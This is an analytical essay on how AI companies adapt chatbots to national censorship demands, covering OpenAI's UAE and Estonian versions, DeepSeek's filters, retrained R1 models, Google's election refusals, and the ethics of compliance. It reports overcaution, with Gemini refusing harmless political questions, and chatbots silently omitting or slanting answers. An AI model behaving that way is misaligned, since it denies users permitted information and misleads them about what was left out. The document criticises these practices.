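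The second change concerns root-level rules, which no user or developer can override. Mowshowitz reports that the new text puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law as a reason for such rules, and calls this a bad change. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One difficult case is a request that is legal where the user lives but criminal where the person it concerns lives.

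### Limits on the promise

OpenAI's promises about notices and objectivity cover the products it provides directly to consumers. Developers who build on its models, and organisations that run ChatGPT for their own members, do not have to follow them. OpenAI reasons that anyone can still turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This is a reasonable answer for a bank customer in London, but it is less helpful to a civil servant whose employer permits only the official assistant, or to anyone in a country that blocks ChatGPT.

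OpenAI applies some red lines to every deployment. It will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes. A ministry that used a tuned version to identify dissidents would cross these lines. It is less clear whether an assistant that praises the government whenever someone asks about politics would count as manipulation.

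OpenAI also pledged, in its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, never to intentionally compromise objectivity through the system messages it writes for products like ChatGPT, which would be an easy way to slant answers. The pledge mentions only these system prompts, but the wider rule on localisation would also apply to post-training and filters in the same products.

Models do not always follow their developers' written rules, so those rules are an imperfect guide to what users will get. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with a set of representative scenarios, and reports overall compliance of 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models are no longer OpenAI's newest, and the scores cover the whole Spec, including tone, so they do not show how often a model would fail to mention a legal omission.

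A filter can add a notice when one of its rules causes an omission, but no rule triggers a notice when a model leaves something out because state media dominated its training text. The user may then assume that the answer is complete.

### A version for Estonian schools

OpenAI's pilot in Estonia is part of ChatGPT Edu, its product for schools and universities. It grew out of AI Leap, a national programme that began in September 2025 with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. The pilot follows the local curriculum, so a pupil who asks about quadratic equations can get help in the order and style that their teacher uses.

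Most of this is the mildest kind of cultural alignment, but a curriculum also contains judgments about history. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, whereas Russian officials have long maintained that Estonia joined it lawfully. About a quarter of Estonia's people speak Russian as their first language, and some pupils will have heard the official Russian account at home. The historical evidence strongly supports what the schools teach, so a chatbot can follow both the curriculum and OpenAI's rule on objectivity. The two would conflict in a country whose curriculum denied a well-documented massacre.

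ChatGPT Edu probably falls outside OpenAI's promises to consumers, since schools run it for their pupils. In Estonia this may make little practical difference because pupils can open the ordinary ChatGPT and compare answers.

### A version for the UAE government

On the day OpenAI published its localisation policy, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on a more difficult project, a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government, with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

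OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for government use. Anonymous sources told Albergotti they expected a chatbot that was fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. These accounts are evidence of what the UAE wanted but do not show that OpenAI agreed to it, and the parties were still working out the details in February.

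OpenAI would make the UAE version through post-training, because training a new model from scratch for one country would cost too much. Post-training can improve a model's dialect by drawing out what it already learned from Emirati text, and it can also teach the model which opinions to favour. An outsider told only that OpenAI had "tuned" the model for the UAE could not tell whether it had changed the model's dialect, its opinions or both.

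People in the UAE would keep access to the global ChatGPT. Albergotti reports that it would follow Emirati law and tell users when a restriction applied. In a hypothetical case, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them might be told that the request violates local law. If the notice said only that the question was illegal, it could frighten a gay teenager away from asking for help. A better notice would explain the restriction and still give him safety advice. In its red lines, OpenAI promises consumers easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", which supports this second kind of notice.

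The government edition has fewer safeguards. It is for an organisation's own use, so OpenAI would encourage notices and objectivity but not require them. If an Emirati official asked it for a briefing on political parties, which do not exist in the UAE, its answer could favour the monarchy, carry no notice, and still comply with most of OpenAI's published rules. A resident who later received a letter based on that briefing would not know about the slant, even if the official did.

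OpenAI's financial ties to Abu Dhabi complicate its position. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, according to Albergotti, and the emirate was a possible source of further funding. The two sides are also building a large data centre in Abu Dhabi. *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI's announcement of that project, uses the phrase "rooted in democratic values". A customer that also invests in OpenAI and hosts its data centre has more bargaining power than the Estonian education ministry, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI would trade away its rules.

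The relationship has since grown. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). One supports a project that converts government rules into a form AI systems can read, then uses OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials make the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it. A senior Abu Dhabi official said the partnership began early that year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*).

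Checking a shipment of cheese against import rules doesn't require taking a political position, and it is unclear how this work relates to the version Albergotti described. Still, its traceability is a useful precedent, because if the government edition did restrict political answers, the same design could show officials which law caused each restriction.

The models for this project run on computers inside the UAE. This arrangement controls where data goes and does not by itself change any answer, but it does limit which models a customer can use. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces notices in which OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra does not support processing in the UAE. Customers who process data there will still have the older GPT-5.6 Terra after OpenAI retires it from the same products elsewhere. A country that insists on local processing may therefore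 get an older model, along with that model's pattern of refusals.

### Handing the local service to a domestic partner

Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for its AI features on iPhones in China, as Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025. In other countries, an iPhone can pass some requests to ChatGPT, which is not available in China. Press reports at the time of Tsai's confirmation said Apple's own models would run on the phone and Alibaba's software would check and filter their output. By June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China had not approved the features, and US officials had questioned Apple about the arrangement.

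Alibaba, Apple's partner in China, supplies things Apple lacks, including a model already registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and staff who know what provincial officials will accept. Apple can leave its models unchanged for users elsewhere, who do not get Alibaba's filter.

Samsung had already done something similar when it launched the Galaxy S24 in January 2024, using Google's Gemini for AI features in most countries and Baidu's Ernie in China. In both cases, the global company keeps its customers in China but leaves the answers to contested questions to a Chinese company.

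A user in Shanghai who asks an iPhone about Taiwan may still think Apple wrote the answer, because Apple's is the only brand they see. Apple may also remain legally responsible after handing the service to another company, since it could still count as a provider under China's Interim Measures.

OpenAI's agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, has some features of this method. According to Stanciuc, the two companies will bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE under a five-year deal, and build products together for large organisations. OpenAI still supplies the models, but if the local company writes the system prompt and adds filters, a pupil in Abu Dhabi may be using a model governed by rules that OpenAI did not choose.

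### Releasing weights for others to adapt

A developer that releases a model's weights lets each country, company or user adapt it. Chinese companies have released weights on a large scale, and their downloadable models can behave quite differently from the services they host.

DeepSeek's app is the clearest example of a developer applying one country's restrictions worldwide. Its filters sometimes let the R1 model begin an answer about Tiananmen Square, then replace the text with a request to talk about something else. Users outside China saw this too. Downloading R1 avoids the filters, but the model's weights also contain restrictions, which others can mostly remove with further training.

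In early 2025, two US companies retrained R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors. The search company Perplexity asked experts to identify about 300 such subjects, collected 40,000 questions about them in several languages, and trained R1 to answer them. It called the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Microsoft released its own version that April and reported that the model answered nearly all the test questions on blocked subjects. Both companies could do this because DeepSeek's licence lets anyone modify and sell R1.

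The name R1 1776 suggests that the retraining also reflected a national viewpoint. Teaching the model what happened in 1989 corrects a factual omission, but how it should discuss Taiwan's status is a choice that readers in Taipei, Beijing and Washington might each make differently.

Downloadable models also weaken a government's control. Albergotti argues that states will find AI harder to censor than social media because small models can run on a phone and dissidents could share versions tuned to question their rulers. A user in Riyadh with such a model could get the flyer about King Salman without asking any company. The user would still be liable for publishing it, and would lose the up-to-date information and other help that a hosted service can give.

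### Refusing everywhere

Google made its chatbot Gemini decline election questions and suggest a web search instead. In February 2024, an Indian government minister accused the company of breaking Indian law over Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. The next month, Google announced limits on election questions in India, as part of restrictions it was introducing in many countries. Google described the policy as caution about an important subject, and it had planned restrictions for the US election before the dispute in India.

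Refusing political questions in every country treats countries alike and is easy to explain, but it also withholds a good deal of harmless information. In 2025 Gemini still declined some simple questions about who held political office. A voter in Toronto who wanted to know how two parties differed on housing could not get an answer, even though no Canadian law forbids giving one.

Google's election rule at least gave users the actual reason for the refusal, unlike the invented policies that the Oversight Board recorded.

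Developers can more easily defend refusing a request worldwide when nearly every country objects to the same harm. For example, xAI's ban on using Grok's X account to undress people in photographs takes away little that users have a right to.

### Policies at Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses the problem with rules about honesty. Operators, the businesses that build on Claude, may restrict what it discusses. But whatever the operator says, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It also shouldn't deliberately weaken an answer while pretending to do its best. Under these rules, the hotel chain could ban political subjects, but its concierge could not present a censored history of the Saudi monarchy as complete.

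Anthropic's constitution treats the rule of law and legitimate authority as considerations for Claude to weigh alongside others, such as political freedom and the interests of minorities. OpenAI's legal exception is more predictable for a government because it gives law a defined place in the hierarchy. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more room to distinguish a ban on fraud from a ban on criticism, but it also makes Claude's responses harder for users to predict.

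Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should give a balanced account of several views on contested public questions unless the user requests a particular one. The company's AI principles, revised in February 2025, refer to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A government's request to leave out one side of a dispute would conflict with the guidelines, and a request for help punishing its critics would conflict with the principles. Neither commitment is as specific as a promise to label each omission made to comply with the law.

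When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the new models refused to answer fewer than 2 per cent of questions on debated political and social topics, compared with 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. Meta presented this mainly as correcting political bias in the United States. Such an average can hide differences between countries, such as those the Oversight Board found in Llama 4 Maverick.

Google, Microsoft and Meta also belong to the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, investors, academics and human rights organisations. Members promise to minimise the effect of government restrictions on expression, for example by interpreting demands narrowly and asking for them in writing. The group drew up these commitments in 2008 for search, email and similar services. They suit requests to delete a web page better than requests to retrain a model, but a company could apply them to both.

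xAI has published many of Grok's system prompts since May 2025. Outsiders can therefore look for standing instructions about a country or a leader, which is more than a general promise of openness offers. The prompts do not reveal what xAI did in post-training or which filters it runs by location.

### Precedents from search and social media

Long before Gemini, Google had to choose between staying out of China and censoring its results there. In January 2006 it opened a Chinese search site that left out results the government had banned. When it removed results, a notice at the bottom of the page said that local law required this. The notice did not list the missing pages, much as OpenAI promises to name the type of missing information without revealing it. In March 2010, after hackers had targeted the email accounts of Chinese human rights activists, Google stopped censoring the site and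 sent users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. China then made that site hard to reach.

Social networks later refined blocking by location. Twitter announced in January 2012 that it could withhold a post or an account in one country and leave it visible elsewhere. It first did so that October, when German police asked it to act against a banned neo-Nazi group, and users in Germany saw a notice in place of the group's posts. In 2020, Facebook used the same method to block users in Thailand from a group with about a million members that discussed the Thai monarchy. Facebook complied with the order under protest and said it would challenge it in court.

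Meta has published a procedure for handling government demands to restrict content. Meta first checks whether the content breaks its own worldwide rules. If it doesn't, Meta reviews whether the request is legally valid and how complying would affect human rights. It may then restrict the content only in the country where it is unlawful. A chatbot developer could follow almost the same steps for a national demand and notify affected users.

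Restrictions meant for one country can affect users elsewhere. In June 2021, on the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings, Microsoft's search engine Bing returned no images for "tank man" to users in the United States, Germany and other countries. The phrase refers to the man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing. Microsoft, which also runs a censored version of Bing in China, blamed accidental human error and restored the images. A search company can correct such a mistake by changing a list, but a developer that has trained a restriction into a model used worldwide may have to retrain the model.

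Large platforms also publish counts of government demands. X reported about 73,000 requests to remove content in the first half of 2024 and said it acted on about 71 per cent of them. Google has published similar figures since 2010. Researchers can use the counts to see which governments ask most often and which companies resist.

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted part of this practice by publishing how many requests they receive from governments for users' data. Those figures do not cover demands to change a model's answers. A count of such demands would also understate their effect, because one order to retrain a model could change millions of answers, while an order to delete a post affects only that post. A useful report would describe the rule the government wanted, the countries and products where the company applied it, and whether users saw a notice.

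| Method | Examples among AI companies | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of a market | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in mainland China | Google's retreat from censored Chinese search in 2010 |
| Blocking by location | xAI's limits on images of real people | Twitter in Germany, Facebook in Thailand |
| Omitting with notice | OpenAI's promise for ChatGPT | Google's Chinese search site, 2006 to 2010 |
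| Separate national version | OpenAI's Estonian pilot and planned UAE government edition | ByteDance's Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere |
| Domestic partner | Samsung with Baidu, and Apple's plan with Alibaba | Apple's Chinese cloud storage, which a local company has run since 2018 |
| Releasing weights | DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta | No close equivalent |
| Refusing everywhere | Google's limits on election questions | Platforms' worldwide content rules |

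## Whether developers should comply: the arguments and replies

Whether companies should obey a national restriction on what a model may say is a moral question, and most of the arguments about it predate chatbots. In the early 1990s, several Asian governments appealed to "Asian values" to defend their own standards on rights, and the arguments for and against that position apply to AI with few changes.

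### A people's right to make its own laws

The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan (1996) argued in *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights* that a people may choose its own laws because it has to live with the results. If looser speech laws led to racial conflict and economic failure in Singapore, no Western critic would pay to rescue the country. Limits on speech are therefore choices "that Singaporeans must make for themselves". Citizens who dislike the limits can vote for a government that will change them. Foreigners in Singapore must obey them too, because no country can have one set of laws for its citizens and another for visitors.

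Kausikan still held that murder and torture are wrong everywhere and that culture cannot justify gross violations of human rights. But he wrote that "universality is not uniformity" and considered the "hard core" of truly universal rights smaller than many Westerners assume.

One of his examples is a foreign publisher in a position much like a chatbot developer's. In 1994 the *International Herald Tribune* printed an article in which Christopher Lingle, an American academic in Singapore, wrote that unnamed governments in the region used a "compliant judiciary" to bankrupt opposition politicians. A Singapore court convicted Lingle and the newspaper of contempt. When critics attacked the paper for apologising in a separate libel case, its president replied that it had no defence under the law in Singapore.

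The same example shows a weakness in the argument. Lingle wrote about how governments use courts against their opponents. If voters can't read that criticism, their failure to change the law is poor evidence that they accept it. The premise about voting fails altogether in Saudi Arabia, which has no elected national parliament. The argument is therefore strongest for laws that people can openly criticise and repeal. It also supports obeying statutes more than it supports following soft law such as SDAIA's Humanity principle, which no legislature has enacted.

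### The culture already in the model

If a developer leaves its model unchanged for Saudi users, the model's answer to the care home question will still reflect somebody's view of family duty, quite possibly a Western one. Supporters of adaptation argue that no model is neutral and that an unadapted one carries the values of the society that produced it. They say a company has no right to impose those values on other people, so it should adopt local ones.

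Nguyen and Nguyen make a similar argument from Vietnam in *Incorporating Cultural Values Into Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Principles*. They deny that there is a "universal code of AI ethics" and cite a 2019 review in which Western countries accounted for 63 per cent of the published codes, while no African or South American country had issued one independently. Their main example contrasts Europe, where films and philosophy present robots as tools or threats, with Japan, where popular culture presents them as partners. A developer could reasonably let an AI companion for elderly people behave more like a friend in Japan than in Europe.

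But the first premise alone does not support government control. The US digital rights groups that oppose the FTC's proposal also hold that no model is neutral, and they conclude that officials should stay out of a model's answers. To conclude that developers have a duty to comply, a supporter must also assume that the government's values are the users' values. Even then, the argument justifies a different default rather than a ban. A user who dislikes a default can ask for something else, but cannot get around a ban so easily.

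Nguyen and Nguyen accept such a limit. They want to balance universalism and relativism, and they repeat the UN special rapporteur's position that culture must not justify discrimination or violations of rights. They also cite the rapporteur's list of cultural rights, which includes the rights to leave a group and to help define its culture. A rule that let only a ministry define Vietnamese or Saudi culture would conflict with those rights.

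Younas also rejects both imposed universal rules and separate moral codes. In Younas's view, fairness in AI could draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity, provided people from each tradition take part on equal terms and help write the principles from the start. This approach is more useful for drafting a standard than for answering a ministry's immediate demand. The condition of equal terms still sets a limit, because a government that silences the other participants fails to meet it.

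### A restricted service or none

A company may think a restriction is wrong and still comply for the sake of its users. If it refuses, the government will block its chatbot or the company will have to leave the country, and users will lose the chatbot's ordinary help as well as the forbidden answers. A restricted chatbot is therefore better for users than none, as long as the company's presence does no greater harm.

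According to the Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts*, some member companies have said publicly that in the longer term they can respect human rights more effectively by staying in difficult countries than by leaving. The initiative lets companies decide which countries to enter or leave, but expects them to consider whether a particular service could help or endanger users there, and whether their presence would improve or worsen government policy.

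Developers also usually have options besides obeying a law or leaving the market. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists other responses to conflicting laws, including complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, and "responsible non-compliance". A company that has tried none of these does not yet know that users would get nothing unless it obeyed.

A restricted service can also do harm. A chatbot that silently omits criticism of a king can mislead users more than a search that finds nothing. The chatbot also keeps records, and a government could demand the names of people who asked for the forbidden material. The Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles* commit members to protecting privacy against demands that conflict with international standards, but a company with staff in the country may find that hard to do. The argument for offering a restricted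 service is strongest when the service tells users that it omits material and stores little about them.

### Who speaks for a culture

In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the economist Amartya Sen (1997) disputed the assumption that governments can state what their culture values. Asia has about 60 per cent of the world's people, and Sen found no values that they all share and that distinguish them from everyone else. Even Singapore, with 2.8 million people at the time, contained very different traditions.

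Sen thought that officials who cited Confucius in support of obedience had read him selectively. When asked how to serve a prince, Confucius said, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." When a governor praised a man for reporting his own father's theft of a sheep, Confucius replied that in his country honest fathers and sons covered up for each other. Loyalty to family and obedience to the state, two supposed Asian values, can therefore conflict. Sen also described the Indian emperor Ashoka, who called for tolerance of all religious sects in the third century BC, and the Mughal emperor Akbar, who let people change religion while the Inquisition was active in Europe.

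Sen did not claim that these men were democrats. He divided the modern idea of freedom into parts, such as the belief that freedom is valuable and the belief that everyone should have it equally. Aristotle valued freedom but excluded women and slaves from it. Old Asian and European texts both contain parts of the modern idea, but neither tradition's texts contain all of it, so no government can dismiss it as foreign to Asia.

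A developer who follows a ministry's list of values may exclude people who belong to the culture. A Saudi woman who quotes the Quran to criticize a royal policy is drawing on Saudi culture as much as the official who wants a chatbot to refuse her requests.

Kausikan granted much of this. He wrote that the debate over rights was also happening within Asian countries, where minorities and independent organisations disagreed with governments. A defender of his position can add that somebody has to make the law, and that a company in San Francisco represents Saudis even less than their government does. This is a good reason not to let developers choose an official Saudi culture, but a weaker reason to let the government choose one, because a model can describe several Saudi views and let the user judge.

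Official appeals to culture can also serve other purposes. Kausikan (2014), in *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason*, recalled that Singapore joined the debate mainly for geopolitical reasons. The new Clinton administration seemed ready to build its China policy around human rights, which could have unsettled the whole region, and Singapore wanted to gain time by giving Washington a broader target than China. Kausikan still believes most rights are contested, and his motive does not refute the argument. But a developer who receives a demand in the name of culture has reason to ask what else the government hopes to achieve.

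### Whether rights change at the border

On Sen's account, even a government that spoke for nearly everyone could not take away the human rights of the rest. These rights "are not derived from the citizenship of any country" but belong to each person as a human being. A state can deny someone a legal right not to be tortured, but the human right remains. Foreigners may therefore defend that person without the state's permission, although Sen added that nobody has to travel the world looking for liberties to protect. On this view, a company does not have to serve every dissident, but it can't treat a user's claim to information as weaker because she lives in Riyadh.

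Kausikan's best reply is that general agreement on rights settles few practical questions. Many European countries have a state church and the United States does not, yet nobody concludes that Europeans lack religious freedom. Britain has stricter libel and contempt laws than the United States. The meaning of a right can also change over time, and not always towards more freedom, as when Western countries narrowed the right to asylum. Someone can therefore believe in free expression and still accept Singapore's limits on it.

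The reply works for disputes at the edges of a right, such as how long a newspaper must stay silent about a trial, but less well for a ban on criticising rulers. Sen gives a practical reason to place such criticism near the core of the right. He observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press had ever had a substantial famine, whereas famine killed between 23 and 30 million people in China from 1958 to 1961. When people can criticise and vote, their government is under pressure to act before a disaster spreads. So even someone who accepts only a short list of universal rights, because survival comes first, has a reason to include the right to criticise rulers.

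### People outside the state

A restriction trained into a shared model also affects people outside the government's authority. The Oversight Board's tests suggest that this already happens, whether or not developers intend it. The Board adds that corporations and international organisations may spread restrictions when they build on such models. For example, a model could soften a report on Cambodia by an aid agency in Geneva without the agency noticing.

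Someone who fully accepts Kausikan's defence of self-government should also object when a Saudi rule affects Canadians. Singaporeans may set their own speech laws because they bear the consequences, but here Canadians bear the consequences of a rule they had no part in making.

A supporter of compliance can answer that this is an objection to careless engineering, because the developer could apply the rule only to users in the country that requires it. That answer is sufficient when the rule is in a filter or a system prompt. When a government requires changes to the model's weights, as China's national standard in effect does, keeping the restriction local takes more work, and the developer has to test that it doesn't affect users elsewhere.

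### Principle 23 and narrow compliance

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are not legally binding, but they are the most widely accepted statement of companies' human rights responsibilities. They cover, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two main UN covenants and core labour standards. Under the Principles, companies should therefore respect the rights in one of those covenants, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, even in Saudi Arabia and mainland China, where the treaty is not binding.

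Under Principle 23, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces with its commentary, companies should obey all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, companies should look for ways to honour the principles behind the rights. They should treat any risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, as they would a risk of fraud. According to the commentary, where local conditions make full respect impossible, companies should still respect human rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and be able to show evidence of their efforts.

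Companies thus have no general permission to break the law, but they still have to judge whether to comply with it. Governments offer them little help. Norway is an exception, since its national plan encourages companies that face such demands to contact the nearest Norwegian mission or the foreign ministry.

The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines*, which its member companies adopt voluntarily, turn the principle into a procedure. If an official phones a member and asks it to stop its chatbot insulting national values, the company should ask for a written demand that gives the legal basis and names the agency and the responsible official. If the only basis is a voluntary AI principle, the law does not require the restriction. Members also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways the initiative's principles do not allow. That promise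 is a useful test for any national edition of a chatbot, such as the UAE version of ChatGPT.

Suppose the official then cites a statute against insulting the king. The company should read it as narrowly as it reasonably can, perhaps by refusing abusive jokes but still answering questions about the king's record. It should also read the state's jurisdiction narrowly, which for a chatbot would mean applying the rule only to users in that country. If the demand still seems too broad, the company can ask officials to change it, seek help from human rights bodies or, in well-chosen cases, go to a local court. It should promptly tell users why they can't get an answer and on whose authority.

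Independent assessors review each member of the Global Network Initiative every two years, and the initiative's board decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts. The assessments are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how a company handled a particular demand.

### What the Oversight Board asks of AI companies

The Oversight Board can bind Meta on individual pieces of content, but its 2026 recommendations to AI developers are not binding. The Board wants developers to publish how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output during training, fine-tuning and review before release, and to report regularly after release. It also wants them to adopt a public policy on demands that conflict with human rights law.

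Users should get a notice when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal request or informal government pressure has led to a refusal or changed an answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. It should cover informal pressure because OpenAI's promised notices might not. After the Board recommended similar notices, Meta began in 2024 to tell users when it had removed their content because of a government request.

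A company cannot disclose a restriction it has not noticed, so the Board also asks for checks at every stage, from choosing training data through alignment and safety testing to filters and conversations with users. If a model refuses to write flyers about the Thai king but writes them about the British one, the developer should find out where the difference began, report it and correct it. Developers should pass on what they learn to business and government customers in standard documents such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

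### Whether these standards are Western too

Kishore Mahbubani, then a senior official in Singapore's foreign ministry, objected that all human rights covenants "were created when the West was in power". Times Higher Education's *Tigers, tigers spurning rights* reports that he expected future agreements to put the rights of society above those of individuals. If he was right about the covenants, a developer who cites the Guiding Principles against a Saudi demand is still imposing a foreign culture.

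Governments have accepted the UN Guiding Principles more widely than this objection suggests. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in June 2011, according to *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2011), and China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were members at the time. A government that endorsed the principles can hardly call it an imposition when a company follows them. But a critic of official "Asian values" who argues that governments aren't the only ones who speak for their cultures can't rely on that vote alone, because it doesn't prove that the cultures agreed.

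A sounder reply is that where an idea came from doesn't determine whether it is justified. Sen pointed out that support from Western writers and politicians cannot weaken an Asian's own claim to liberty. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor has argued that peoples can agree on human rights norms for different reasons, as a Buddhist and a secular liberal might both condemn torture. Such agreement is probably easier to find on torture than on blasphemy.

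The other two standards have narrower origins. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust it does not control, though the board's members come from around the world. The Global Network Initiative tells companies to consult regional human rights norms, but its guidance lists only the African, American and European treaties, not the Arab Charter, which requires expression to conform to society's values. It also tells companies to apply whichever norm most protects the individual. A Saudi official could fairly say that this guidance decides the disagreement in advance.

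The objection is much weaker against the procedural rules. A government can put its demand in writing without sharing anyone's view of blasphemy, and a developer can tell users that a law has shaped an answer without judging whether the law is good. An official who wants the restriction but opposes telling users about it needs a reason other than culture.

### Two cases

A chatbot might suggest only alcohol-free drinks when users in Saudi Arabia ask for party ideas, but give a cocktail recipe to anyone who requests one. The same chatbot might refuse to explain the country's counter-terrorism law, which prosecutors have used against critics. If a woman in Jeddah asked whether a post about her imprisoned brother could break that law, the chatbot would decline to discuss it. The company might record both behaviours as respect for local values.

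| Premise | Alcohol-free default | Refusal to explain the law |
|---|---|---|
| People can change a rule they dislike | Yes, by asking for a cocktail | Much harder if they can't learn what the rule is |
| The model has to favour some view | Yes, since any list of drinks starts somewhere | No, since it can report the law's wording and penalties |
| Users are better off than with no service | Yes, and they lose almost nothing | Perhaps, but the gap could lead to prison |
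| Official values may silence members of the culture | No, since people who drink still get an answer | Yes, since critics need the answer most |
| The user has a right to the information | Yes, and the default respects it | Yes, and the refusal denies it |
| The rule could reach people abroad | A small nuisance | A lawyer in Toronto could not get help for a Saudi client |

Both sides could accept the drinks default because it adapts the model without withholding information from anyone. It might not satisfy a prosecutor who thought the recipe itself was illegal.

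Even those who favour compliance have reason to reject a model's refusal to summarise a statute about the monarchy. Kausikan defended Singapore's limits on speech partly because published laws defined them and an open court applied them. People cannot support, obey or repeal a law that nobody will explain to them. The argument about neutrality does not justify the refusal either, because summarising a statute does not require a view about the monarchy.

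The strength of the objection depends mainly on whether users can get past the restriction and whether it hides what people need in order to judge the restriction itself. If the chatbot refused cocktail recipes outright, Saudi users would lose something, but they would still know about the rule and could argue against it. A clear law, applied only in Saudi Arabia and with a notice to users, might then justify the refusal to someone who accepts self-government, though Sen's view of rights would still count against it. If the chatbot warned the woman in Jeddah that her question was sensitive and then answered it, most of the objection to its behaviour would disappear.

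A developer who received a demand for the second behaviour could first ask for its legal basis. The Saudi state publishes the counter-terrorism law, so the official would have to cite a rule against explaining a public document. Without such a rule, local law and the woman's rights do not conflict, and the chatbot should answer her. If there were such a rule, the company could challenge it, refuse to apply it or leave. If it complied for now, it should at least tell her that an order prevents it from explaining the law and, if the law allows, where to read the text.
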